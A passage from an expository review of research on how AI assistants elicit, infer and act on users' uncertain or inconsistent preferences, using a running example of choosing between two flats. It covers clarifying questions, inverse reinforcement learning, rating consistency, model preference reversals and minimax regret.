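Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out household tasks, such as making an omelette, in a text-based simulation. The simulated user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied between 56% and 59% of the simulated user's preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, and used about one eleventh as many questions.

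With the examples, REVOIR beat the assistant that always asked by about six points. REVOIR can't have gained that lead by asking more questions, so it must have asked better ones or made better use of the answers.

A second test used ambiguous factual questions. Two rival methods asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent, whether or not this would improve the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, they were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting a standard agent reason for longer did not have the same benefit as REVOIR. Above a low level of reasoning effort, the agent asked very few questions.

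REVOIR also asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a correction gives the assistant information too. For the flats, a question would therefore be worth more before the assistant signs a lease than before it books a viewing.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same rule, in which the assistant asks whenever the expected gain exceeds a fixed penalty per question. One task was to predict which of three flights a user would choose, given eight features of each flight and the user's past choices. Across all tasks, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty was high. In a guessing game with the highest penalty, it scored below an assistant that never asked, so it overestimated what an answer would be worth.

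### The intent behind the simulated answers

All these methods are designed to find an intent or preferences that the user has before the conversation. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' formal model, the user starts with an intent that determines every answer. Dong and colleagues give each user a fixed set of preferences. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) scores an assistant by the number of questions it asks and by how close its output comes to the user's "true preferences".

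This assumption affects how useful a question appears. If REVOIR simulated a user who cared about evenings at home choosing a flat, the simulated user would favour flat B whether the question was in dollars or in minutes. REVOIR would therefore treat either question as reliable and act on the first answer.

Part of this could be fixed by having the simulated user answer as the contingent weighting model predicts, with a different weight for each type of question. REVOIR would then learn that a single answer is weak evidence. But it would still have to score each flat against an intent, and a user whose weight depends on the question has not supplied one. REVOIR also puts the scores for different intents on one scale from 0 to 1, which again makes the common-scale assumption. Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of REVOIR's designers, also led the work arguing that people may have no common scale for their values.

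The simulated answers can also be inconsistent because they come from a language model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tested this by asking six models about the same tradeoffs in two formats. One format asked for the most a described user would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. For example, a model might estimate that the user would pay up to $1,900 for flat A and $2,220 for flat B. If the rents are $1,400 and $1,800, it should also estimate that flat B must get $80 cheaper to match flat A. For flights, flats and hotels, the answers in the two formats differed widely, and averaging repeated answers did not remove the gap. An assistant that relies on simulated answers may therefore estimate a different value for asking its question depending on how it words the simulation.

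Nguyen-Hien and colleagues evaluated REVOIR only with simulated users. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach with 76 people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They used simulated users to train a model to ask questions that recovered the most important missing details, then had people describe a photograph so that the assistant could recreate it. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, finished sooner, and got images closer to the photograph. The questions were about 21 words longer, so the extra reading offset some of the benefit of answering fewer questions.

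Pranav M R and colleagues point out that participants had a stable target because they could look at the photograph throughout, and that further experiments are needed on uncertain or changing preferences. A person choosing between two flats has nothing comparable to check an answer against.

### When a question does more harm than good

An assistant doesn't need to ask a question if no answer could change which option is best. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark around this case, with tasks that include choosing a flat. An assistant should act if one option is best under every preference consistent with the available information, and ask if different possible preferences favour different options. For example, if the user's statements are consistent only with weights from 0.56 to 0.8, the assistant should take flat A without asking. This rule needs no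 probabilities or common scale, because it compares the flats at one weight at a time. However, it requires a question whenever different possible weights favour different flats, even if the difference between the flats is trivial.

GPT-6-Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it already had enough information to act. The instructions partly explain these errors. In a separate set of paired tasks, one task in each pair called for action and the other for a question or another intervention. The model got both right in 76.7% of pairs, and in 98.3% when the prompt spelled out what each type of response had to contain.

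Other questions shouldn't go to the user, because the assistant can find the answer itself. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 19,000 steps in simulated customer service for shops and airlines, and found that 89.1% of the cases concerned facts the assistant could look up, such as the rules on changing a ticket. Choosing a home probably involves more matters of taste, but the assistant should still look up the service charges and the real door-to-door journey times, and ask only what the user alone can settle.

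A good question can have a downside that time and word counts don't measure. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as finding a flat in Chicago. Half of them first answered two questions, each offering two options with a benefit and a drawback. The assistant then made recommendations, and two out of three broke a requirement in the person's instructions.

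| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied. They had some reason to accept more recommendations, since these took account of their answers, but not to accept faulty ones. They accepted faults more often on topics the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% for other topics). A user who has just said they prefer trains to buses may assume the assistant has dealt with transport, and overlook that the last train leaves before their shift ends. To counter this, the assistant could list the user's firm requirements beside its recommendation and show how the flat meets each one.

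Asking can also change the preference it is meant to find. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) notes that a language model told to stay neutral can still shift people's preferences in a short exchange. Such a shift can substantially change which flats a model recommends. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) changed one sentence about the user's priorities and kept the 120 available listings the same. The median rent of the model's recommendations changed by $646 a month, and the median commute by 12.3 minutes. Even when the user put rent first, the recommendations cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable flats, so an assistant can elicit a priority carefully and still fail to act on it fully.

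### Users who can't answer yet

A question also fails when the user doesn't know enough to answer it. CoPref, a model by Saracay and colleagues, distinguishes between features that need a plain question, an example or an explanation. Someone looking for a flat can usually say how many bedrooms they need. They may have to see some rooms before they know how much daylight they want, and they may need an explanation before they have any view on an energy rating.

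In their sweater study, 44% of the 25 participants had features of all three kinds. Gender was the only feature everyone treated the same way, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark with simulated shoppers who follow this model. An assistant talks to a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, judging only by the features they have formed a preference about. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target item, which comes from a real customer's history.

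Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category in the conversational setting. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

Much of the drop came from how the models talked to shoppers. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a plain question was enough for every feature, but 27.7% when some features needed an example or an explanation. It asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of them only confirmed something the shopper had already made clear. No model volunteered an explanation of a technical feature, and the models' examples often repeated features the shopper already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the item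 descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 36% to 46%.

However, CoPref models missing knowledge better than unstable tradeoffs, because its target item is fixed and its preferences never reverse. The user choosing a flat already knows which direction they prefer on each attribute, so in CoPref they would have no preferences left to construct. But they still can't say how much rent a minute is worth, and CoPref doesn't represent that number.

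Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make similar assumptions in *DiscoverLLM*. Their simulated users begin with a vague intent, such as wanting a poem about an animal, and recognise a more specific one when the assistant brings it up. These simulated users never abandon an intent, and the assistant can only bring out possibilities they already lean towards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may construct an intent entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over it.

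These models are still useful for preparing a tradeoff question. Someone who has never commuted for 50 minutes could try the journey to flat A at rush hour before the assistant asks what avoiding that commute would be worth to them.

### Writing a better question

When a user is choosing between two flats, the most direct question is which one they want. The assistant only needs to know whether the user's tradeoff rate is above or below $13.33 a minute, and their choice answers that. An exact rate becomes useful when the assistant has to screen hundreds of listings, because one answer can then guide many decisions, though any error in it also affects many of them.

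Concrete options are easier to judge than abstract priorities. The assistant can describe two real listings, with the rent and commute of each, instead of asking how important commuting is. Kim and colleagues found that open questions often failed with simulated users who had not yet formed an intent. When they told two untrained models to help users discover what they wanted, one mainly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer, and its results got worse, while the other offered concrete options and improved. In a study with 75 people doing writing tasks, a model trained to switch between exploring options and refining them raised satisfaction and saved time. Zheng and colleagues' questions also used concrete options and raised satisfaction, but people then checked the recommendations less.

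The question should also state the ranges, as in swing weighting. The assistant could say that rents run from $1,200 to $2,000 and commutes from 10 to 60 minutes, and ask which improvement from worst to best would matter more. It should store those ranges with the answer.

Neither step removes the effect of the units a person answers in, so an important decision may call for asking again in a second format. Asking more questions in the same format is a weaker check. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fitted weights to people's answers and then tested them on ten more questions per person. Among participants who had also explained their answers in words, the weights predicted 82.3% of the new answers. This is evidence that the weights describe how people answer such questions, but a user whose weights depend on the format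 could pass the same test.

A simple example shows when a second format is needed. Suppose half of all users have a stable weight, and the other half follow the wording:

| Type of user | Share | Answer in dollars | Answer in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, favours flat A | 25% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stable, favours flat B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows the wording | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the assistant asks in dollars, 75% of users answer 0.6, but only a third of those would give the same weight in minutes. Anyone who answers 0.5 has gone against the format's usual effect, so the assistant can take flat B without a second question. It can save time by first using the format that works against its expected recommendation. If it expects to recommend flat A, it should ask in minutes first and stop if the user still favours flat A. This works only if the formats shift most users' answers in the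 directions shown, which is plausible for the flats but would need testing.

The standard formula gives the second question no value in this example if the assistant can only pick flat A or flat B. After an answer of 0.6 in dollars, none of the remaining users has a stable weight that favours flat B, so a second answer would give the assistant no reason to switch. The second question helps only if the assistant can do something else when it finds a conflict, such as telling the user about it. Asking it is probably worth the extra minute for a year-long lease, but probably not for a choice of film.

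When the answers conflict, the assistant should show the user both and explain what each implies. It could say, "Your answer in dollars implies that you prefer flat A, but your answer in minutes implies that you prefer flat B. Does either answer leave out something that matters to you?" The user may find a reason to prefer one answer, as in a reconciliation session with a decision analyst. They may also change the second answer only to appear consistent, so the assistant should ask for the reason as well as the new number.

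The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Tests with assistants | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use concrete options | Tested with real users for satisfaction and time, but not for whether they bring out a stable tradeoff | People form some preferences only after seeing examples |
| State the ranges | Not tested in the assistant studies above | Decision analysts' experiments on swing weighting |
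| Ask in two formats | Tested on language models standing in for users, but not on users themselves | Many experiments in which people's answers differ between formats |
| Show the user any conflict | Not tested in the assistant studies above | Decision analysts' practice, and experiments in which people often leave their inconsistencies unchanged |

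## Can an assistant infer the resolution from what it has seen?

An assistant that doesn't ask, or that gets conflicting answers, may still have a record of what the user has done, such as which listings they saved, which flats they turned down after a viewing, and whether they usually pay extra for a faster train. Economists and AI researchers have standard methods for estimating a person's tradeoffs from such a record.

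### The logistic choice model

Most of these methods assume that people tend to choose the better option, and that they make fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows. In the logistic choice model, the probability that the user takes flat A over flat B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · [V(A) − V(B)]))

Here k measures how reliably the user picks the better flat. If k is zero, the user is equally likely to pick either flat, and if k is very large, the user almost never picks the worse one. AI researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality and often assume it in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

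For the two flats, V(A) − V(B) is 1.1w − 0.6. The assistant looks for the values of w and k that make the user's recorded choices most likely. It needs choices between several pairs of flats, because choices between A and B alone can't distinguish a reliable user who slightly prefers A from an erratic one who strongly prefers it. With more pairs, the assistant can estimate w from the price per minute at which the user's choices switch, and k from how sharply they switch.

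Suppose k is 50:

| Weight on rent | V(A) − V(B) | Chance of choosing flat A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 95% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 8% |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 56% |

If half of the user's record implies a weight of 0.6 and the other half implies 0.5, pooling them gives a weight of 0.55 and a value gap of 0.005. The assistant would then report a single weak preference for flat A, even though the user clearly prefers flat A in one setting and flat B in the other. A longer record with the same mix would only make the assistant more confident in the 0.55 estimate.

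The assistant could avoid this by noting the setting of each choice and fitting a separate weight for each setting, as in the contingent weighting model. It would recover 0.6 and 0.5, but would still have to decide which weight to act on.

The model also uses people's mistakes to measure how strongly they prefer something. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that without an assumption such as Boltzmann rationality, watching someone learn to choose well generally reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how strongly they prefer it. The paper adds that real people don't meet this assumption, because it requires estimating the value of every option perfectly.

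### Preferences and errors that produce the same behaviour

A longer record of a person's behaviour can't make up for a missing assumption about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

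Consider a user who takes flat A when thinking in dollars and flat B when thinking in minutes. Several explanations fit:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| A weight of 0.6 on rent | Well in dollars, but thinking in minutes distorts the choice |
| A weight of 0.5 on rent | Well in minutes, but thinking in dollars distorts the choice |
| A weight of 0.6 in one setting and 0.5 in the other | Well in both |
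| The worse flat each time | So badly that they always take the opposite of what they want |

All four predict the same choices, so more choices of the same kind can't rule any of them out. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct for errors in a user's behaviour and find the preference the user would have without them.

An assistant can't reliably infer what a person wants by picking the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that absurd explanations do very well. Saying that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way requires little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the last row of the table, adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible explanation needs more detail, because it has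 to state how far each bias moves each answer. In the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, for instance, it would have to explain why arbitrary numbers seemed to affect the price of chocolate more than the price of wine.

This part of the argument is less secure than the proof. It depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that sensible explanations are more complex.

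People manage to work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people tend to want and which mistakes are plausible. They easily rule out the row where the user wants the worse flat, but they don't help much with the other three rows, since each describes an ordinary person.

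Biased perception causes a similar problem. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly picks an option and sometimes misperceives whether it succeeded. Suppose a user's train is on time half the time, but they remember half of the late trains as on time. They will behave exactly like a user with accurate memory whose train is on time 75% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that when a bias is fixed in this way, an observer who sees only the user's actions can't do better than chance at telling whether the user is biased.

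In their simulations, an observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the two users apart. An assistant with punctuality records could do the same and correct the user's impression of the train, but there is no such record of how much the user values a minute of their time.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect whether a user has a bias towards discounting bad news about options they already favour. The observer makes an option fail repeatedly and watches whether the user gives it up. This took 16 to 27 rounds in their simulations. Biechy and colleagues consider the method far too disruptive for real users and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

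### What the added assumptions cost

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, compared several assumptions that can make the inference possible again. They simulated people moving around a grid looking for rewards. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some gave in to temptation, and half also had random noise in their choices. The researchers inferred each one's goals from their behaviour and measured how much of the available reward a good planner would earn by pursuing those inferred goals.

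| Assumption about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses perfectly | 67.0% |
| Chooses better options more often (Boltzmann) | 79.7% |
| Has the same biases in every task, and chooses fairly well | 86.4% |
| Has the same biases in every task, and their goals in some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| Has the same biases in every task, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

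The last row is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann's result would predict, because the method cannot distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A wrong assumption can be almost as damaging. Assuming perfect choice earned only 8.5% when the simulated person's choices were randomly noisy but otherwise unbiased.

Learning the biases also had a drawback: it required a neural network that could only approximate planning. For a simulated person who chose perfectly, an exact model of their planning earned 98.1%, while the versions that learned the biases earned less than 90%. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

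For the user choosing a flat, the assistant could assume scale compatibility, meaning that each question adds weight to the attribute the user answers in. If dollars and minutes each add 0.05, the underlying weight is 0.55 and flat A wins. If dollars add 0.06 and minutes add 0.04, the weight is 0.54 and flat B wins. Both pairs of numbers fit the user's two answers perfectly, so the assistant's pick depends entirely on which pair it assumes.

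Using cases where the goal is known wouldn't settle this either. If one flat is both cheaper and closer to work than another, the assistant can be confident that the user prefers it. Choices between two such flats would show how careless the user is, but they involve no tradeoff, so they can't show how a question distorts tradeoffs.

When the assistant knows a person's bias, it can sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the reward they prefer, so their behaviour reveals their preference.

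Economists who model sequences of choices have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience, and that economists and AI researchers add different assumptions to suit their aims. An assistant's designers also have to choose assumptions, and a user who sees only the recommended flat can't tell what they are.

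Most of these methods assume that the user has a stable goal. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) criticises this assumption, arguing that people construct preferences from memories, social context and a sense of who they are. If so, a weight fitted to the user's record summarises their choices in past situations. It may predict what they will do in similar ones, but it doesn't measure a stable preference.

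### Combining evidence that conflicts

An assistant often has both a user's statements and their past behaviour, and the two may disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually taken cheaper ones. The options are:

| Price | Duration |
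|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours |
| $2 | 5 hours |
| $6 | 2 hours |
| $9 | 1 hour |

Her statement favours the one-hour flight, but her history favours the nine-hour one. If the assistant averaged the two and valued an hour at a dollar, it would book the five-hour flight, which neither supports.

The usual way to combine evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, which works if the assistant has modelled both sources correctly. If it hasn't, the result can be wrong but appear precise. Suppose the assistant treats the flat user's 0.6 and 0.5 as two measurements of one weight, each with a standard error of 0.01. The standard formula gives 0.55 with a standard error of 0.007, which implies a 74% chance that flat A is better. This estimate appears more precise than either answer, even though it is five of the original standard errors away from each.

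Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend treating such a conflict as a sign that at least one model of the person is wrong, and becoming less certain. The assistant should keep both tradeoffs and everything in between as possibilities, and check with Alice before booking. For the flats, the possibilities are all the weights from 0.5 to 0.6, a range in which either flat could be the better choice. When both sources lead to the same behaviour, the assistant can usually act on it, though the sources could share a mistake.

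### Ratings that may not be preferences

Developers of language models infer preferences on a much larger scale when they train the models on people's ratings. The 2026 paper by Ghafouri and colleagues sorts the ratings into four kinds:

| Kind of rating | Where it comes from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
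| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, or the question is faulty | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps a weak one | Use it for training |

They propose testing consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing several items that concern the same value.

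They applied the first test to PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which a person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one constructed case, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't describe ratings in general. The classification depended on their own judgment about whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about.

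Inconsistent raters skewed the results in PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful various requests are. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, so the inconsistencies did not average out. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way would improve the trained models.

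The format of the rating task also matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that people gave to answers shown in pairs with scores for the same answers shown one at a time. The two sets of scores ranked the answers differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people attend to different qualities in the two formats, much as Hsee and colleagues found when people evaluated job candidates.

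An assistant can run the same tests on a single user. It can check whether someone saves the same flat again a week later, or still rejects a flat when its listing is reworded. But it can't remove inconsistent raters, because there is only one user. It can at most ignore some answers, such as random-looking ratings of kitchen tiles from a user who has never mentioned kitchens.

Answers that people form only when asked still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from. For the flat user, this works only if the contexts resemble ordinary life rather than the questions the assistant happened to ask.

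Consistent answers can also hide a misunderstanding. A user who always takes "commute" to mean only the time on the train, not the walk at each end, would pass every consistency test and still lead the assistant to infer the wrong weight.

### Tradeoffs that come from the language model

When the assistant has little record of the user, its choice depends on the tradeoffs its language model makes by default. These tradeoffs can change with how the question is asked, just as people's do.

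A preregistered experiment in 2026 ran the classic test for preference reversals on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, using 25,920 separate calls. In some calls, a model chose between a safer bet and a long shot. In others, it set a selling price for one of them. Because the calls shared no memory, the experiment compared the patterns of choices and prices. If a model chose the safer bet 70% of the time but priced it higher only 40% of the time, a randomly drawn choice and pair of prices would disagree in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases.

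| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| All disagreements | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Smallest disagreement the answers allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Random answers would also disagree about half the time, but equally often in each direction, whereas the models mostly made the same reversal as the gamblers in Las Vegas. The bottom row shows the disagreement that would remain if the choices and prices were paired in the most favourable way. At the highest reasoning setting, this remainder fell by only 7 points while total disagreement fell by almost 18, so more reasoning seems to have removed more scatter than bias. The models could compare bets in general, since they rarely contradicted themselves when one bet was plainly better.

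The experiment couldn't rule out that the models learned this pattern from published accounts of preference reversals. The cause hardly matters to the user choosing a flat, because an assistant that picks a flat in one step and estimates each flat's worth in another could favour a different flat in each.

Studies of hotel bookings measure tradeoffs closer to those between the flats. They fit a logistic choice model to a language model's bookings, then divide the weight on each attribute by the weight on price to get the language model's willingness to pay for that attribute. Dividing also cancels k, so researchers can compare language models that choose erratically with ones that choose reliably.

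Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel and compared the results with an earlier survey of guests. These are the values in Hong Kong dollars a night when the models knew nothing about the user:

| | Guests | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
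| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

The guests' figures aren't the right answers for any particular user, but the models differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the guests. The models valued the club highly partly because its description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. A shorter description cut its value by about half in all three models. Adding a few sentences about boats and sunsets roughly doubled the value of the view for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A landlord could presumably raise an assistant's valuation of a flat in the same way.

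Adding the user's history didn't reliably fix the problem. When the prompt included three past choices, each for the more expensive room, the value of club access rose more than sixfold for Llama 3.3 70B and about tenfold for Gemini-3.1-Pro, to roughly HK$8,500. Three choices can't support such a figure, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. If the club were the only other difference, a guest who valued it at HK$1,700 would make the same choices as one who valued it at HK$8,500. When told that the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the cheapest room every time. Reusens and colleagues advise keeping a person involved in such decisions.

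A larger comparison suggests that each model has some stable leaning. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 choices between New York hotels. Five, all small, chose whichever hotel came first in at least 88% of cases. Among 20 models with clear tradeoffs, the value of one extra point in a hotel's review score ranged from $68 to $1,071 a night. More capable models chose more consistently, but their preferences weren't more alike. Even within one family, the value was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for its smallest version.

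Kireyev then changed the format for six of the models, and their dollar values moved a great deal. For example, asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its value for a review point from $1,020 to $147. But the order of the models, from those that most favored saving money to those that most favored quality, stayed much the same. An assistant's designers could therefore use such a test to learn whether their model leans towards saving money, but they shouldn't rely on the exact dollar values.

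Rewording can also change a model's decision. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas without changing the facts, and three small models reversed 28.6% of their decisions on average. Emphasising values that supported the option the model had rejected had the largest effect, flipping 36% to 47% of decisions. Plain paraphrases flipped 18% to 22%, so much of the instability has nothing to do with values. More vivid wording had no more effect than paraphrasing. Because the researchers aimed each rewrite against the model's first choice, their figures show how easily someone could steer a model, and ordinary changes in wording would probably flip fewer decisions. Remedies from earlier research, including instructions in the prompt, made the models more sensitive to rewording.

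### When inference is good enough

Inference still has advantages. It takes none of the user's time, and it avoids the false confidence that Zheng and colleagues saw in people who had just answered an assistant's questions. A long record also covers more moods and settings than an answer given at one moment. And many of the choices in it cost the user real money, unlike choices in imaginary tradeoffs.

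Inference works best when the person's recorded choices favor the same option in every setting. The assistant can then rank listings without resolving the conflict, as under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but flats A and B remain unranked.

The past choices should also resemble the new one. A user who takes taxis when their employer pays has shown little about how much extra rent they would pay for a shorter commute. The assistant needs to know how the options were displayed, too. If it sorted listings by rent, the user may have saved cheap flats because they came first. If it then shows only cheap flats, the user will keep saving them, which can make its estimate of their preferences look more accurate than it is. Including some flats near work that cost more would let the user contradict the estimate.

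The estimated weight should come from the user's choices rather than the language model's defaults. A simple logistic model fitted to 50 saved and rejected listings would show how uncertain the weight is, whereas a language model given three examples may infer an extreme one. If the language model makes the final comparison, the assistant can repeat it with the flats in reverse order and descriptions of equal length, and discard the result if the winner changes.

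The remaining condition is that mistakes should be easy to undo. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an AI system that is unsure of someone's goals should start on a plan but pause before any step that would close off an option the person might want. For the flats, the assistant could book viewings of both and put flat A first based on the record. It should stop before paying a deposit on flat A or letting the application for flat B lapse. If the user cancels the first viewing and keeps the second, the assistant has learned something about the tradeoff, and the only loss is one cancelled appointment.

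## When should an assistant leave the choice open?

If the user views both flats and still can't choose, the assistant has to either pick one or leave the choice to the user. It needs a way to tell which comparisons the user's answers have settled.

### A winner at every admissible weight

A weight is admissible if nothing the person has said rules it out. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule from earlier work in decision analysis, under which one option beats another only if it has the higher value at every admissible weight. To compare flats A and B, the assistant finds the minimum and maximum of V(A) − V(B) over the admissible weights. If both are positive, A wins, and if both are negative, B wins. Otherwise, neither wins.

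If the assistant accepts both of the user's weights, 0.5 and 0.6, and every weight between them, V(A) − V(B) ranges from −0.05 to +0.06, so neither flat is better at every weight.

The rule can still shorten the list. Suppose flat C costs $1,350 a month and has a 60-minute commute:

| | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.475 | 0.530 |
| Flat B | 0.525 | 0.470 |
| Flat C | 0.406 | 0.488 |

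Flat C has a lower value than flat A at both ends of the range of w. Because values change in a straight line as w changes, flat C's value is also lower everywhere in between, so the assistant can drop it. Flat C saves $50 a month over flat A for 10 extra minutes, which would suit only someone who values a minute at less than $5 a month. But flat C beats flat B when w is 0.6, so if another tenant takes flat A, the assistant should put flat C back on the list.

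Pan and colleagues prove that narrowing the set of weights can settle more comparisons but never reverses one the rule has already settled. So the assistant can drop flat C now, as long as later answers stay within the range. They also prove that any rule that settles more comparisons than this one must sometimes declare a winner that is no better than the loser at some admissible weight.

The weak point is how the set of weights is derived from the user's answers. If the user picks flat A on Monday, w must be above 0.545, and if they then pick flat B on Tuesday, it must be below 0.545, so no weight fits both choices. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) makes this objection to methods that narrow the set with each answer, because they assume that people never contradict themselves. Treating the two answers as the ends of a range avoids the problem,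 but the answers don't establish that the range ends there, since the answer to a third question might imply 0.45 and widen it.

### The smallest worst case

Minimax regret is a way to pick a flat without narrowing the range. The regret of taking a flat at a given weight is how far it falls short of the best available flat:

Regret of flat x at weight w = highest V at w − V(x)

The assistant finds each flat's largest regret over the admissible weights, then picks the flat for which that figure is smallest.

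| | Regret at w = 0.5 | Regret at w = 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Flat B | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Flat C | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.119 |

Flat A is the best choice by this criterion. According to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Savage originally suggested the criterion but did not endorse it. It is appealing because it limits the loss without any estimate of how likely each weight is. *UCP-Networks* (2013) considers it reasonable when no such estimate is available.

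Flat A leads flat B by only 0.01, and small changes remove that lead. Measured in dollars, the two flats tie at $80 a month each. If the user had filled in a commute of 26 minutes for flat B instead of 25, the lowest weight would have been 0.49, flat A's largest regret would have been 0.061, and flat B would have won.

A new listing can also change the result. Suppose a flat at $1,920 with a 10-minute commute comes on the market. At a weight of 0.5 it is better than flat B, which raises flat A's largest regret to 0.075. The new flat's largest regret is 0.07, and flat B's is still 0.06. The assistant would switch from flat A to flat B, although neither flat has changed and the user has said nothing new.

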